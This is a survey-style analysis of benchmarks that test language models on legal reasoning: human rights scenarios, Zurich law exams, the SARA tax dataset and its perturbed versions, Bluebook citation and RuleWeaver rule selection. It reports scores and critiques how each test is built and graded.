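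Other tests have no correct answers. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 1,152 invented scenarios and measured how often they endorsed limiting a right. The models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights more often than on civil and political ones. Human rights law allows many rights to be limited, so this is not necessarily a legal mistake. The models also endorsed more limits in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. That is harder to defend, because the law doesn't change with the language of the question.

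### A pilot on the right to water

The pilot, published in August 2026, is the first part of a planned benchmark called HumRightsBench. It has nine scenarios, which the team drafted from UN committees' comments, experts' reports, court decisions and textbooks. In one, thousands of poor families live in Aqualess Heights, an informal settlement in the fictional state of Hydronia. The communal standpipes are often dry, and water from private boreholes is unsafe and costs several days' wages.

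Each scenario has several sub-scenarios that raise different legal questions. In one, women and children walk for hours to contaminated water sources and risk cholera. In another, Hydronia has a "Water for All" policy but spends its money on large industrial projects.

The questions follow the steps of IRAC, except that proposed remedies replace the conclusion. Thais and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Human rights practitioners rarely produce a simple verdict, and the scenarios are too short to establish for certain that a violation occurred. Each sub-scenario has five questions:

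| Step | Question, in short | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Which obligation did the state most clearly violate? | The option in the key |
| Issue | Which type of failure is most present? | The option in the key |
| Rule | Which of these rules best applies? | The option in the key |
| Application | Rank these rules, typically five to seven, by relevance | An order close to the key's |
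| Remedies | List up to ten things the state could do | A list similar enough to the reference |

The obligations are to respect a right by not interfering with it, protect it by stopping others from interfering, and fulfil it by taking active steps. The types of failure are structural, process and outcome. The rule question names each treaty and article but doesn't quote the text, so the model must answer from memory.

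The team tested four models in May 2026, five times on each question:

| Question | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Qwen 3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation violated | 52.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 | 39.4 |
| Type of failure | 67.5 | 59.5 | 71.0 | 51.9 |
| Applicable rule | 71.5 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 49.4 |
| Ranking of rules | 22.5 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Remedies | 55.0 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 53.1 |

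The question about the violated obligation is the closest to application, since it gives facts and asks for a legal result. The leading models did much worse on it than on choosing the rule, which depends more on recall. But part of this gap may come from the answer key. Human rights experts rated the questions from 1 to 5, and on average 91% of their ratings for the rule questions were 4 or 5, compared with 73% for the issue questions. Some experts thought a sub-scenario could involve several types of failure, so the team changed the wording to ask which was "most" present, but the answer can still be disputed. For example, the paper treats Hydronia's neglect of Aqualess Heights in its budget as a structural failure, but it could also be a failure of process, since the state has a policy and doesn't fund it.

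The ranking scores are low mainly because of how the task is scored. An answer passes if its Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order, is at least 0.7. Five rules make ten pairs, so a passing answer can have at most one pair in the wrong order. A random order would pass about 4% of the time with five rules and less often with more rules, so Qwen did no better than chance.

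The answer key also ranks binding treaties above non-binding documents, while the prompt asks for an order of "relevance and applicability". A model could reasonably rank General Comment No. 15 first, because the comment is about water and Article 11 never mentions water, but it would lose the point. Thais and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking task barely goes beyond recall and doesn't show whether a model can reason about the facts of a case. Their conclusion that models were worst at identifying issues is true only if the ranking task is excluded.

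The remedy scores mean very little. Software grades each answer by how close the model's list of remedies is in meaning to the reference list. To choose the pass mark, two people rated 40 answers, but their agreement on which ones should pass was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.02). On answers not used to set the pass mark, kappa was only 0.12. Qwen, a small model, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 on remedies, but that may just reflect the grading.

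The pilot is also small. At least three experts were supposed to review each scenario, but so many volunteers dropped out that three of the nine scenarios were never rated. All of GPT-5's and Gemini's scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 40 questions of each type. With 40 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the pilot can't rank the three leading models, though it suggests that Qwen knows the treaties less well. The pilot shows that experts can recognise the scenarios as realistic and that models differ on them, but it covers only one right, so it can't support conclusions about human rights law in general.

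### Law exams from Zurich

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, built from 340 exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. The latest version has 7,537 questions in German and English, of which 2,841 are open and 4,696 are multiple-choice. The exams contained only 761 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The team split these into single statements and recombined them, so many of the 4,696 questions overlap.

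A typical multiple-choice question lists two to five statements and asks which are correct. The options are combinations, such as "i and iii", and the distractors are drawn at random from the wrong combinations. Scores therefore depend heavily on the number of options. A model that is sure about two of five statements and guesses among the combinations that fit them will be right about 70% of the time with four options, but only 12.5% of the time with all 32. On 385 questions about Swiss law, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32. The lower figure is how often it judged all five statements correctly, which would take about 81% accuracy on each statement if its errors were independent.

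The professors wrote reference answers to the open questions, giving the expected reasoning as well as the result. Some of these answers are lists of points, marked with a plus if the student must affirm the point, a minus if the student must deny it, and both signs if either view is acceptable when well argued. This is a sensible way to handle legal questions without an agreed answer, and the human rights pilot has nothing like it.

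Three model judges mark each answer from 0 to 1 against the reference, and the lowest mark counts. To check the judges, three legal experts marked 50 answers. Each expert's marks were compared with the average of the other two experts' marks. The judges' mark was closer to that average than the expert's mark was for 34 to 37 of the answers, depending on the expert. Only nine of the 50 answers concerned international law.

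| Model | Open questions (out of 100) | Multiple choice, four options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 24.0 |

On multiple-choice questions with 16 options, the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at about 52% each. Fan and colleagues conclude that models struggle particularly with open questions, but the scores don't establish this because the two formats use different questions and scoring. Open answers earn partial credit, while a multiple-choice answer is wrong if the model misjudges one statement.

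### How much of the exam is about treaties

Models did better on international law than on Swiss law in both open and multiple-choice questions, though Fan and colleagues show this only in charts. Language may explain much of the difference. In the open test set, 369 of the 510 international questions are in English, compared with 9 of the 1,596 Swiss ones, and models generally scored higher in English. The multiple-choice questions add little information about treaties because 91.5% of them are about Swiss law.

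The "International" label is also broad. Its largest course is US business law, with 87 open questions, more than the combined total for human rights (11) and the use of force and humanitarian law (60). The group also includes international criminal law, sales law and international organisations, which rely heavily on treaties, and comparative company law, which doesn't.

Some international questions depend on a national statute. In one from the arbitration course, A and B live in Switzerland and C lives in France. Their contract sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to French courts, and B wants to start arbitration against A. The question is whether the Swiss Private International Law Act governs the clause's validity. According to the reference answer it doesn't, because the Act requires a party from abroad and Switzerland's highest court counted only the parties to the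 proceedings, A and B. One model concluded that the Act applied, relied on the wrong article and scored 0.2.

The reference answer is now out of date. Since 2021 the test under the Act has been based on the parties to the arbitration agreement, who include C. The model's conclusion would therefore probably be right today, though its reasoning would still be wrong. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the law may have made some answers obsolete.

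### Treaty skills with little testing

In PolicyBench, Bao and colleagues' published questions on US civil nuclear agreements have much clearer answers, because they ask only for stated facts, such as a date of entry into force or a condition for transferring reactors. The date is also simpler than for most human rights treaties, because an agreement between two states takes effect for both at once, while a treaty with many members takes effect later for states that join later.

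None of these benchmarks systematically tests whether a model checks which states a treaty binds. The Aqualess Heights scenario doesn't specify whether Hydronia has ratified the ICESCR or made any reservations, so the question about the applicable rule can only be answered by assuming that the treaty applies. The human rights pilot and the Zurich exams also don't compare answers with and without the treaty's text, which would help to separate recall from application. *IntLawNER* (2026), another benchmark for international law, tests the recognition of names in texts rather than legal reasoning.

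Models' understanding of the duty to realise rights progressively is also largely untested. Thais and colleagues plan questions that distinguish this duty from the minimum that every state must provide. They also plan questions on which legal test fits the facts, and scenarios on education and due process. They can already change details in their scenarios, such as the location or the group affected, to check that a model's reasoning stays the same when it should. Changing legally relevant facts could also test whether a model applies the rules correctly. For example, Hydronia could be rich in one version and nearly bankrupt in another, or it could have ratified the treaty in one and only signed it in the other.

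## Tax statutes applied to facts: the SARA dataset

Tax law is easier to test than human rights law, because the facts of a case usually lead to a single amount of tax. SARA, a dataset from 2020, supplies the statute with each case, so a model hardly needs to recall the law. Scores on SARA are now high. In *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came within 10% of the correct tax in 96.7% of cases. But SARA has been public for six years, and most models do worse when researchers change the numbers in its cases and rules.

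### Nine sections and 376 cases

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduces SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, which is based on nine sections of the Internal Revenue Code, the US federal tax statute. The sections cover tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions, exemptions and the unemployment tax that employers pay. The researchers removed very specific rules, such as those on employing sailors, and any references to law outside the nine sections. The resulting text is about 16 pages long and still has many exceptions, cross-references and time limits.

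For each subsection, the team wrote one short case where it applies and one where it doesn't, and a law professor checked them. This produced 276 yes-or-no questions. In another 100 cases, the question is how much tax someone owes. The team made these by combining random pairs of the earlier cases and fixing any inconsistencies by hand. LegalBench includes both kinds among its interpretation tasks.

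One yes-or-no question concerns section 151(b), which gives a taxpayer an exemption for a spouse if the couple does not file a joint return and the spouse has no income and is nobody else's dependent. In the question, Alice and Bob are married and file jointly, and Bob has no income. Alice cannot claim the exemption for Bob because they file a joint return. GPT-4, with the full statutory text in its prompt, answered that she could and gave the joint return as one of its reasons.

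Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. The Prolog program answers every question correctly. The language models of 2020 did no better than chance on the yes-or-no questions, and removing the statute hardly changed their scores. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) introduced a second version of SARA, which several later studies use. The paper breaks statutory reasoning into four steps: finding the placeholders in a rule (such as "a taxpayer"), linking those that refer to the same thing, working out how subsections connect, and filling the placeholders with the facts of a case.

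### A couple's tax for 2018

In one of the tax cases, Alice and Bob have been married since 2012 and have a son, Charlie. They live apart, and Alice pays 40% of the costs of the home she shares with Charlie. In 2018 they earned $36,991 and $41,990, filed jointly and took the standard deduction. Their tax follows from four sections:

1. Section 7703 treats some people who live apart from their spouse as unmarried, but only if they file separately. Alice and Bob therefore count as married.
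2. Section 63 gives a married couple filing jointly a standard deduction of $24,000 for 2018. Their income is $78,981, which leaves $54,981.
3. Section 151 sets personal exemptions to zero from 2018 to 2025, so they get no exemption for themselves or for Charlie.
4. Section 1(a) sets the tax at $5,535 plus 28% of the amount above $36,900. That is $5,535 + 0.28 × $18,081 = **$10,597.68**.

OpenAI used this case in the livestream that introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 gave the same answer, $10,597.68. Under the actual law, the couple would have owed $6,216.72. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) explain in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* that SARA's edited section 1 leaves out subsection (j), which contains the lower rates for 2018 to 2025. When they put it back, GPT-4 switched to those rates and gave the correct answer.

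The second answer is better evidence than the first that GPT-4 applied the statute, because GPT-4 could not have got it from the file for this case. That file has been online since 2020, with the facts on line 2 and the first answer on line 5, so GPT-4 could have learned the first answer in training.

GPT-4 did less well on the rest of SARA. It answered 67% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Of the 100 tax calculations, it got 31 right to within a dollar and 76 to within 10%. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found 30 mistakes in the 22 answers that were further off, all of them misreadings of the statute rather than arithmetic errors. In ten cases, GPT-4 denied personal exemptions for years before 2018, although the statute abolishes them only from 2018.

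### Statutes that no model had seen

GPT-3's results left it unclear how much of a SARA score comes from reading the statute. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested the model on 100 of the yes-or-no questions. GPT-3's best score was 71%, which fell to 38% when the statute was removed from the prompt. But with ten worked examples in the prompt, it scored 57% with or without the statute. GPT-3 could also name eight of SARA's nine sections from their text alone, so its training data clearly included the tax code.

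To rule out any help from memory, the researchers wrote software that invents statutes:

1. It builds a tree of definitions. The width is the number of terms that fall under each defined term, and the depth is the number of levels of definitions.
2. It fills the tree with made-up words and numbers the parts like the US Code.
3. It invents a person and a fact, such as "Alexis is a portle".
4. It asks whether a randomly chosen subsection is applicable to that person. Half the correct answers are yes and half are no.

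In one of the simplest statutes, section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or parkinse. Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly as any oxideney or chastiles, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any portle or frestes. GPT-3 had to decide whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle. It restated all three definitions correctly but wrongly answered yes. Alexis is a parkinse under (c) and therefore a rolang under (a), so (b) doesn't apply to her.

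| Width | Depth | Definitions in the statute | GPT-3, no examples (%) | GPT-3, two worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 78 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 70 | 98 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 69 | 97 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 75 | 87 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 75 | 81 |

When GPT-3 was given no examples, about 97% of its errors were "yes" answers to questions whose correct answer was "no". Half the questions had the answer "no", meaning that the provision did not apply, and GPT-3 got roughly half of these wrong, which is no better than chance. It got almost none of the others wrong. The legal layout did not cause these errors, because GPT-3 scored about the same (73%) when the definitions were a list of numbered sentences.

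Some of these errors probably came from the question's wording. Section 1001 as a whole does apply to Alexis, so a reader could take "applicable" loosely, and two examples were enough to clarify what it meant. With larger statutes, though, GPT-3 still made mistakes after seeing the examples, such as looking up subsection (b)(2) when the question was about (c)(2). It made a similar error with the real tax code, correctly identifying Alice as Bob's stepmother but then applying the subparagraph for parents instead of the one for step-parents.

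The method remains useful even though GPT-3 is long obsolete, because the software can generate new statutes for every new model. But the statutes contain no exceptions, dates or amounts, so a perfect score would show only that a model can follow a chain of definitions.

### Translating the law into a program

SARA's Prolog version suggests another approach, in which a language model translates the case into a program and a computer runs it to get the answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026), first released in 2025, tested models on the 100 tax cases in three ways. The models answered directly, wrote a program containing both the rules and the facts, or wrote only the facts and used rules that people had already translated. For the third method, each model also saw the five most similar cases with their translations.

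An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the researchers counted this as an abstention. The table shows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Model | Direct answer | Model writes rules and facts | Model writes only the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
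| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

When the models had to translate the rules themselves, only o3 got more cases right than when it answered directly. All four made fewer errors, mainly because they abstained. GPT-5 avoided 11 wrong answers but lost 23 right ones. Accepting an answer only if two attempts agreed could reduce errors further. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match the result of its program using the human-written rules, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, and left 53 for a human.

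The last column does not fairly measure whether a model can apply a statute, because people had already turned the statute into rules. The model only had to record the facts in the right form, for example by entering a marriage as an event with two participants and a start date. The similar cases used as examples may also have helped more than they would in practice. SARA's tax cases are combinations of the same shorter cases, so some examples may have shared whole sentences with the case being tested.

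Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what it would cost a company to offer such a service and pay for its mistakes. If the model overstates the tax, the company pays the excess. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the amount owed, whichever is larger, the company pays 20% of the shortfall, as under the US penalty. An abstention costs $270, the average an American spends on filing taxes.

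By this measure, GPT-5's direct answers cost $299 per case, more than sending every case to a human. With the human-written rules, the cost fell to $15.78, of which five abstentions account for $13.50. The nine wrong answers therefore cost only about $25 each. One likely reason is that smaller understatements, such as an answer that is $4,000 too low, cost the company nothing under the formula, while an abstention costs it $270. These estimates also depend heavily on a few cases, since SARA includes people who owe hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Direct answers from o3 cost $6,432 per case, even though 56 of them were right.

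Later results confirm that translating statutes into a program helps only as much as the model's program is correct. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave models 35 of SARA's hardest tax cases and had them write the rules as a new program each time. GPT-5.1 scored 44% this way and 16% when answering directly, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better answering directly (41% against 22%). With so few cases, each score has a margin of error of about 15 points. In the cases that OpenAI's models got wrong on every attempt, about half the errors were in recording facts, such as filing status, and a third were in writing the rules.

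Newer models are much better at writing tax programs, at least from official forms. In *Law and Order* (October 2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues had models translate the 2025 tax forms and instructions into code, then tested the code on returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025). In the original TaxCalcBench results, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed only 32% of returns without an error. A common mistake was to calculate the tax from the percentage rates instead of the official lookup table, which gives slightly different amounts.

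| Returns with no errors (%) | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Direct answer with web search | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Program written in one attempt | 95 | 52.5 | 55 |
| Program after ordinary debugging | 100 | 95 | 92.5 |
| Program after repair line by line | 100 | 85 | 72.5 |

Han and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 66% for a model alone and 100% for their method, which finds the line of the form where a program goes wrong and has the model rewrite that part. Ordinary debugging did as well as this method for GPT-6 and better for the two Claude models. The comparison with direct answers is also a little uncertain, because the percentages seem to come from 50 returns for direct answers and 40 for programs, but this difference can't explain such a large gap. Once a program is correct, it can be used for every taxpayer, so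 testing it is worth the effort.

Forms are easier to work from than statutes because officials have already turned the law into numbered steps. The 100% result therefore shows that GPT-6 can follow detailed instructions, but it is weaker evidence that the model could produce the same program from the Internal Revenue Code.

### The same cases with different numbers

A model that gets an old SARA case right may have applied the statute or seen the case in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues tried to tell these apart in *Reasoners or Translators?* (May 2026). They first asked models to pick out the original wording of a SARA case from a list that also contained three reworded versions and "none of the above". They corrected the scores for chance and for each model's preference for certain positions in the list. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 about 64% to 73% depending on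 its settings, and GPT-4o 25% to 29%.

These scores suggest that many models were trained on SARA, but they don't show that the models memorised the answers. A model might also pick the original because it reads more naturally than versions in which software has swapped words.

The team then altered SARA itself. They changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, or the numbers and dates in the rules, or both. They made each change in the English text and in the Prolog version, so they could run the program to get the new answers. The 12 models either answered directly or translated the facts into Prolog, with human-written rules. These are their average scores:

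| Version of SARA | Yes or no, direct (%) | Yes or no, Prolog (%) | Exact tax, direct (%) | Exact tax, Prolog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 | 94 | 58 | 83 |
| Amounts in cases changed | 83 | 95 | 53 | 79 |
| Numbers in rules changed | 83 | 94 | 56 | 80 |
| Both changed | 78 | 92 | 50 | 80 |

(The yes-or-no columns cover only questions that involve numbers.)

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the direct scores and that translation into logic is more robust. The drop of 8 or 9 points on exact tax is reasonable evidence that some models relied on familiar numbers. But the drops don't match the quiz results very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest quiz score, about 80%, but lost only 2 points when both cases and rules changed, while GPT-5.1 scored about 50% and lost 16 points.

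The larger drop on yes-or-no questions is harder to interpret. With both changes, GPT-5 fell from 98% to 73%, while GPT-4o, a much weaker model, stayed at 80%. But when the models had to calculate the tax in cases with both changes, GPT-5 was right 74% of the time and GPT-4o only 15%. A model that can calculate the tax should also be better at judging whether a stated amount is correct, so lost familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Where the case amounts changed, the false statements were off by only 1% to 5%, which may have made them harder to reject than the original ones. The answer key could also contain errors that affect only direct answers. If the wording of a changed rule didn't quite match its Prolog version, a model that followed the wording would be marked wrong. The team checked the new rules by hand, but only some of the new cases.

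When only the rules change, the model translates the same facts as before, and the software applies the new rules. The stable Prolog scores therefore don't show that the model understood the new rules, although the method is useful for keeping a tax system up to date.

Altered statutes can still show that a model used the text, which old cases can't. The model must have done so if its answer changes correctly when a rule changes, as GPT-4's did when section 1(j) was put back. Invented statutes are a stricter test, because even a general knowledge of tax law doesn't help with made-up terms such as "rolang" and "portle". Neither kind of test shows how a model handles an unfamiliar exception, because the altered version of SARA changes only numbers and dates and the invented statutes contain only definitions.

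### Contradictory facts

Sadowski and Chudziak's September 2026 results are the latest on SARA's tax cases. They used 91 of them and tested six models, with the statute in the prompt:

| Model | Within 1% of the correct tax (%) | Within 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4 | 91.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81.3 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6 | 29.7 |
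| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4 | 17.9 |

The last two models scored low largely because every model had to reply with a single number, and these two did no reasoning before they answered. In the May study, GPT-5.2 was allowed to reason and got 73% of the tax cases exactly right.

Sadowski and Chudziak focused on how models handle incomplete or contradictory facts. In one case, Alice was paid $39,212 in 2017, Bob had no income, and they filed separately. Alice owes $6,621, taking into account the exemption for Bob under section 151(b). One altered version leaves out Alice's income, and another adds a sentence saying that the couple filed jointly. The models could answer "null" if the facts didn't determine the tax.

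When a needed amount was missing, the models almost never gave the original answer (at most 1.3% of the time). This is some evidence against memorisation, since a model that had learned the answers could have produced them anyway. Most models usually abstained, but Qwen3.7-Plus answered $0 in almost half of these cases.

Contradictions were a bigger problem. The four most accurate models abstained in at most 15% of the contradictory cases and gave the original answer in 63% to 76%. GPT-5 mini, for example, still answered $6,621 when the text said that Alice and Bob had filed both jointly and separately. The same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when Sadowski and Chudziak asked them to check the facts instead of calculating the tax. In that test, GPT-5 mini identified the exact conflict in Alice and Bob's filing status.

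The practical remedy is to run this check alongside the calculation and discard the answer if the model reports a contradiction. Doing so lowered accuracy on the ordinary cases by at most 5.1 points. The check caught at least 95% of conflicts about filing status but only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents are not real contradictions, because a person can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent. The check is also unreliable for detecting missing facts, since the models reported one 80% of the time on the original, solvable cases.

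## Long rulebooks in the prompt: the Bluebook and RuleWeaver

SARA's edited tax statute is about 16 pages long, and a LegalBench prompt often contains one short rule. With a longer rulebook, a model must first find the provisions that govern the case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 63% of legal citations right when its prompt included the relevant parts of the Bluebook, the standard American citation manual. In RuleWeaver, a test with 200 rules in the prompt, eleven models cited on average about three of the five rules needed for each question. But models also often failed when they were given every necessary rule, so selecting rules is only part of the difficulty.

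### A manual for citations

The Bluebook prescribes how American lawyers cite cases, statutes and other sources, including abbreviations and typeface. It is unpopular, but many law schools teach it and courts and law reviews rely on it, according to LLRX's *YIKES! The Bluebook’s Generative AI Is Flawed* (2026). Its Bluepages cover court documents and its Whitepages cover law review articles. The two sometimes conflict; for example, a court document italicizes case names, but a full citation in a law review footnote has them in ordinary type.

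The Bluebook study, first released in 2025 and since revised with newer models, has two benchmarks. The first contains 2,058 questions, some from textbook exercises on court documents and the rest from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review*. Of these questions, 914 ask for a whole citation and the others ask for one part of it. The model gets the details of a source, such as the parties, volume, page, court and year. Software compares its answer with the answer key character by character, including italics and small capitals.

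The second benchmark is the competition law students enter to become journal editors. Five top law reviews graded an entry written by an earlier GPT model with reasoning switched on, and it scored far below the students' average. It placed 131st at one school, and at another it scored below every student who got in. The competition also tests proofreading, which the model did well, so its marks probably overstate its citation skills. At two of the schools, though, the graders knew which entry was the model's.

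On the first benchmark, six models working from memory got an average of 42.6% of citations entirely correct. Scores ranged from 22.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3% for Claude Opus 5. Ignoring typeface raises the average to about 61%, so roughly a third of the incorrect citations were wrong only in their italics or small capitals.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol the rules. They also tried a third method, in which the model only extracts the details of the source and ordinary software applies the rules:

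| GPT-5.6 Sol | Court documents (%) | Law reviews (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 66.3 | 18.1 | 42.2 |
| With the relevant rules in the prompt | 79.2 | 47.1 | 63.1 |
| With software applying the rules | 84.0 | 73.8 | 78.9 |

Reasoning helped less than the rules did, raising the score from memory only to 47.5%.

For the second row, the researchers gave the model excerpts chosen for each type of citation, rather than the whole manual. The excerpts came to between 17,000 and 67,000 tokens. The model still had to find the relevant provisions within them, and it got more than a third of the citations wrong.

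### Three steps in one citation

The study divides the work into identifying the controlling provisions, combining them into a procedure, and executing the procedure exactly. Citing a 1909 decision of the Kentucky Court of Appeals shows how each step can fail. The correct citation is "Roland v. O'Neal, 122 S.W. 827 (Ky. 1909)".

1. **Identify.** A citation to a state's highest court gives only the abbreviation of the state. Before 1976, Kentucky's highest court was its Court of Appeals. A model that misses either point will use the usual abbreviation for a court of appeals.
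2. **Combine.** The model has to compare the year of the decision with 1976 before it chooses an abbreviation. If it abbreviates the court's name first and then merely copies the year, it will go wrong even with both provisions in view.
3. **Execute.** Every character has to be right. In a court document, leaving the case name in ordinary type makes the answer wrong, although any reader could still find the case.

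In the 2025 version of the study, a model wrote "Ky. Ct. App. 1909". The answer alone doesn't show whether the mistake happened at the first step or the second, and the study doesn't score the steps separately.

Some of its results do suggest trouble selecting the right rules. From memory, GPT-5.6 Sol got 76% of basic case citations right for court documents and none for law reviews. The zero probably has a single cause, such as putting every case name in italics. With the rules in the prompt, the law review score rose to 46%. The excerpts contained the rules for both kinds of document, so the model may have made many of the remaining errors by following the wrong set.

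The results for citations of court filings support the same conclusion. The rules raised the score for court documents from 45% to 85%, while the law review score stayed at 5.4%. Three of the four provisions the researchers picked specifically for filings came from the part on court documents.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.5% on statutes in electronic databases, with or without the rules. The study treats this as evidence that access to rules is not enough when a format is very intricate. But the prompt for these statutes seems to have lacked the manual's table of state codes, which gives "La. Child. Code Ann." as the abbreviation for Louisiana's Children's Code. The prompt for printed state statutes did include the table, and the score on those rose from 33% without the rules to 62% with them. The model may therefore have failed on electronic statutes partly because the prompt left out a rule it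 needed.

The software that applies the rules works from a form with fields for the parties, the volume and so on. When the form is filled in correctly, the software produces the right citation for every question in the original benchmark and for 98.2% of 228 new ones. The researchers corrected a few errors in the answer key while building the software, which may slightly inflate the first figure. When the six models filled in the form, their average accuracy rose from 42.6% to 75.0%.

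The study concludes that models are limited by their ability to execute the rules, not by their access to them. The software's success supports the somewhat broader claim that models handle the source's details better than the rules. Because the software takes over all three steps of working with the rules at once, its success doesn't show which step is hardest for models.

### How RuleWeaver makes its rules and scenarios

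Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, measure rule selection separately. They built their test in three stages:

1. A language model extracted 11,145 simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and books. Automatic filters and a manual check reduced these to 200, with 50 from each source. One rule from a contract requires a manufacturer to get written approval before changing a process. One from a book banishes anyone excommunicated from the Church from entering Rome.
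2. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, complicated each rule in five rounds. In the first four, it made a term more general, added a requirement, or reversed a condition or an outcome. In the fifth, it wrote four versions, including one with an exception, one with a conflicting rule that takes priority, and one with a duty that nothing can override. The average length grew from 18 words to 71.
3. For each scenario, the same model took five of the complicated rules and planned how the conclusion of one would feed into the next. It wrote a piece of story to trigger each rule, then merged the pieces and added a question.

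After automatic and human checks, this produced 96 scenarios averaging 753 words. Half use rules from a single source, and the other half mix sources. As with the invented statutes in the previous section, a model can't rely on having learned these rules in training.

The tested model receives the scenario, the question and a pool of rules. The pool contains the five necessary rules, either alone or mixed with irrelevant ones for a total of 100 or 200. A pool of 200 rules of average length is about 14,000 words long. The model has to cite each rule it uses by number.

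Yu and colleagues calculate recall and precision from these citations. Recall is the share of the five necessary rules that the model cites, so it measures selection from the prompt rather than memory of the law. Precision is the share of the cited rules that the model applies correctly. If a model cites four of the necessary rules and one irrelevant rule, and applies three of those five rules correctly, its recall is 4/5 (80%) and its precision is 3/5 (60%).

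A model judge also gives the whole answer a score out of 100. It uses nine criteria, such as correct handling of exceptions, and each earns either all of its points or none. These are some of the results with 200 rules, averaged over the two kinds of scenario:

| Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | 72 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 72 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 75 | 45 |
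| Kimi K2.6 | 66 | 56 | 30 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 59 | 45 | 25 |
| Average of all 11 models | 59 | 64 | 37 |

Kimi K2.6 found as many of the necessary rules as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but its answers scored 19 points lower. Mixing the sources made the necessary rules harder to select, and average recall fell from 65% to 53%.

These scores probably understate what the models can do, because Yu and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could and set it to low for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answer score is also strict. Its largest criterion, worth 18 points, requires the answer to follow the essential links in the reference's chain of reasoning, so a sound answer that reasons differently could lose all 18. The models earned only 14% of these points. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.76 to 0.84, while people's scores correlated with one another's at 0.93 or higher.

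### How much selection matters

In the first section's terms, a score with the right provision in the prompt is about *a*. A long rulebook adds another factor. If *s* is the chance that the model selects the right rules from it, then

score with a long rulebook ≈ *s* × *a*

A test that supplies one short rule sets *s* to 1 and can't detect a model that is poor at selection. RuleWeaver can, because it asks the same questions with and without irrelevant rules. MiniMax M2.7's answer score was 40.5 with only the five necessary rules and 25.4 with all 200. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.63 as a rough value for *s*. (It is rough because these are marks for partly correct answers, not shares of right ones.)

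The irrelevant rules therefore lowered MiniMax M2.7's score by about 15 points, but it had already lost almost 60 without them. When the pool contained just the necessary rules, the model cited only 85% of them and misapplied 44% of those it cited. So low recall can also mean that a model failed to cite a rule that was easy to find.

Across the eleven models, 28% of answers cited all five necessary rules. These answers were no more likely than the others to meet the criterion for the final conclusion; about a third of each group did. One reason may be that a model can include every necessary rule by citing many rules, including some it misunderstands.

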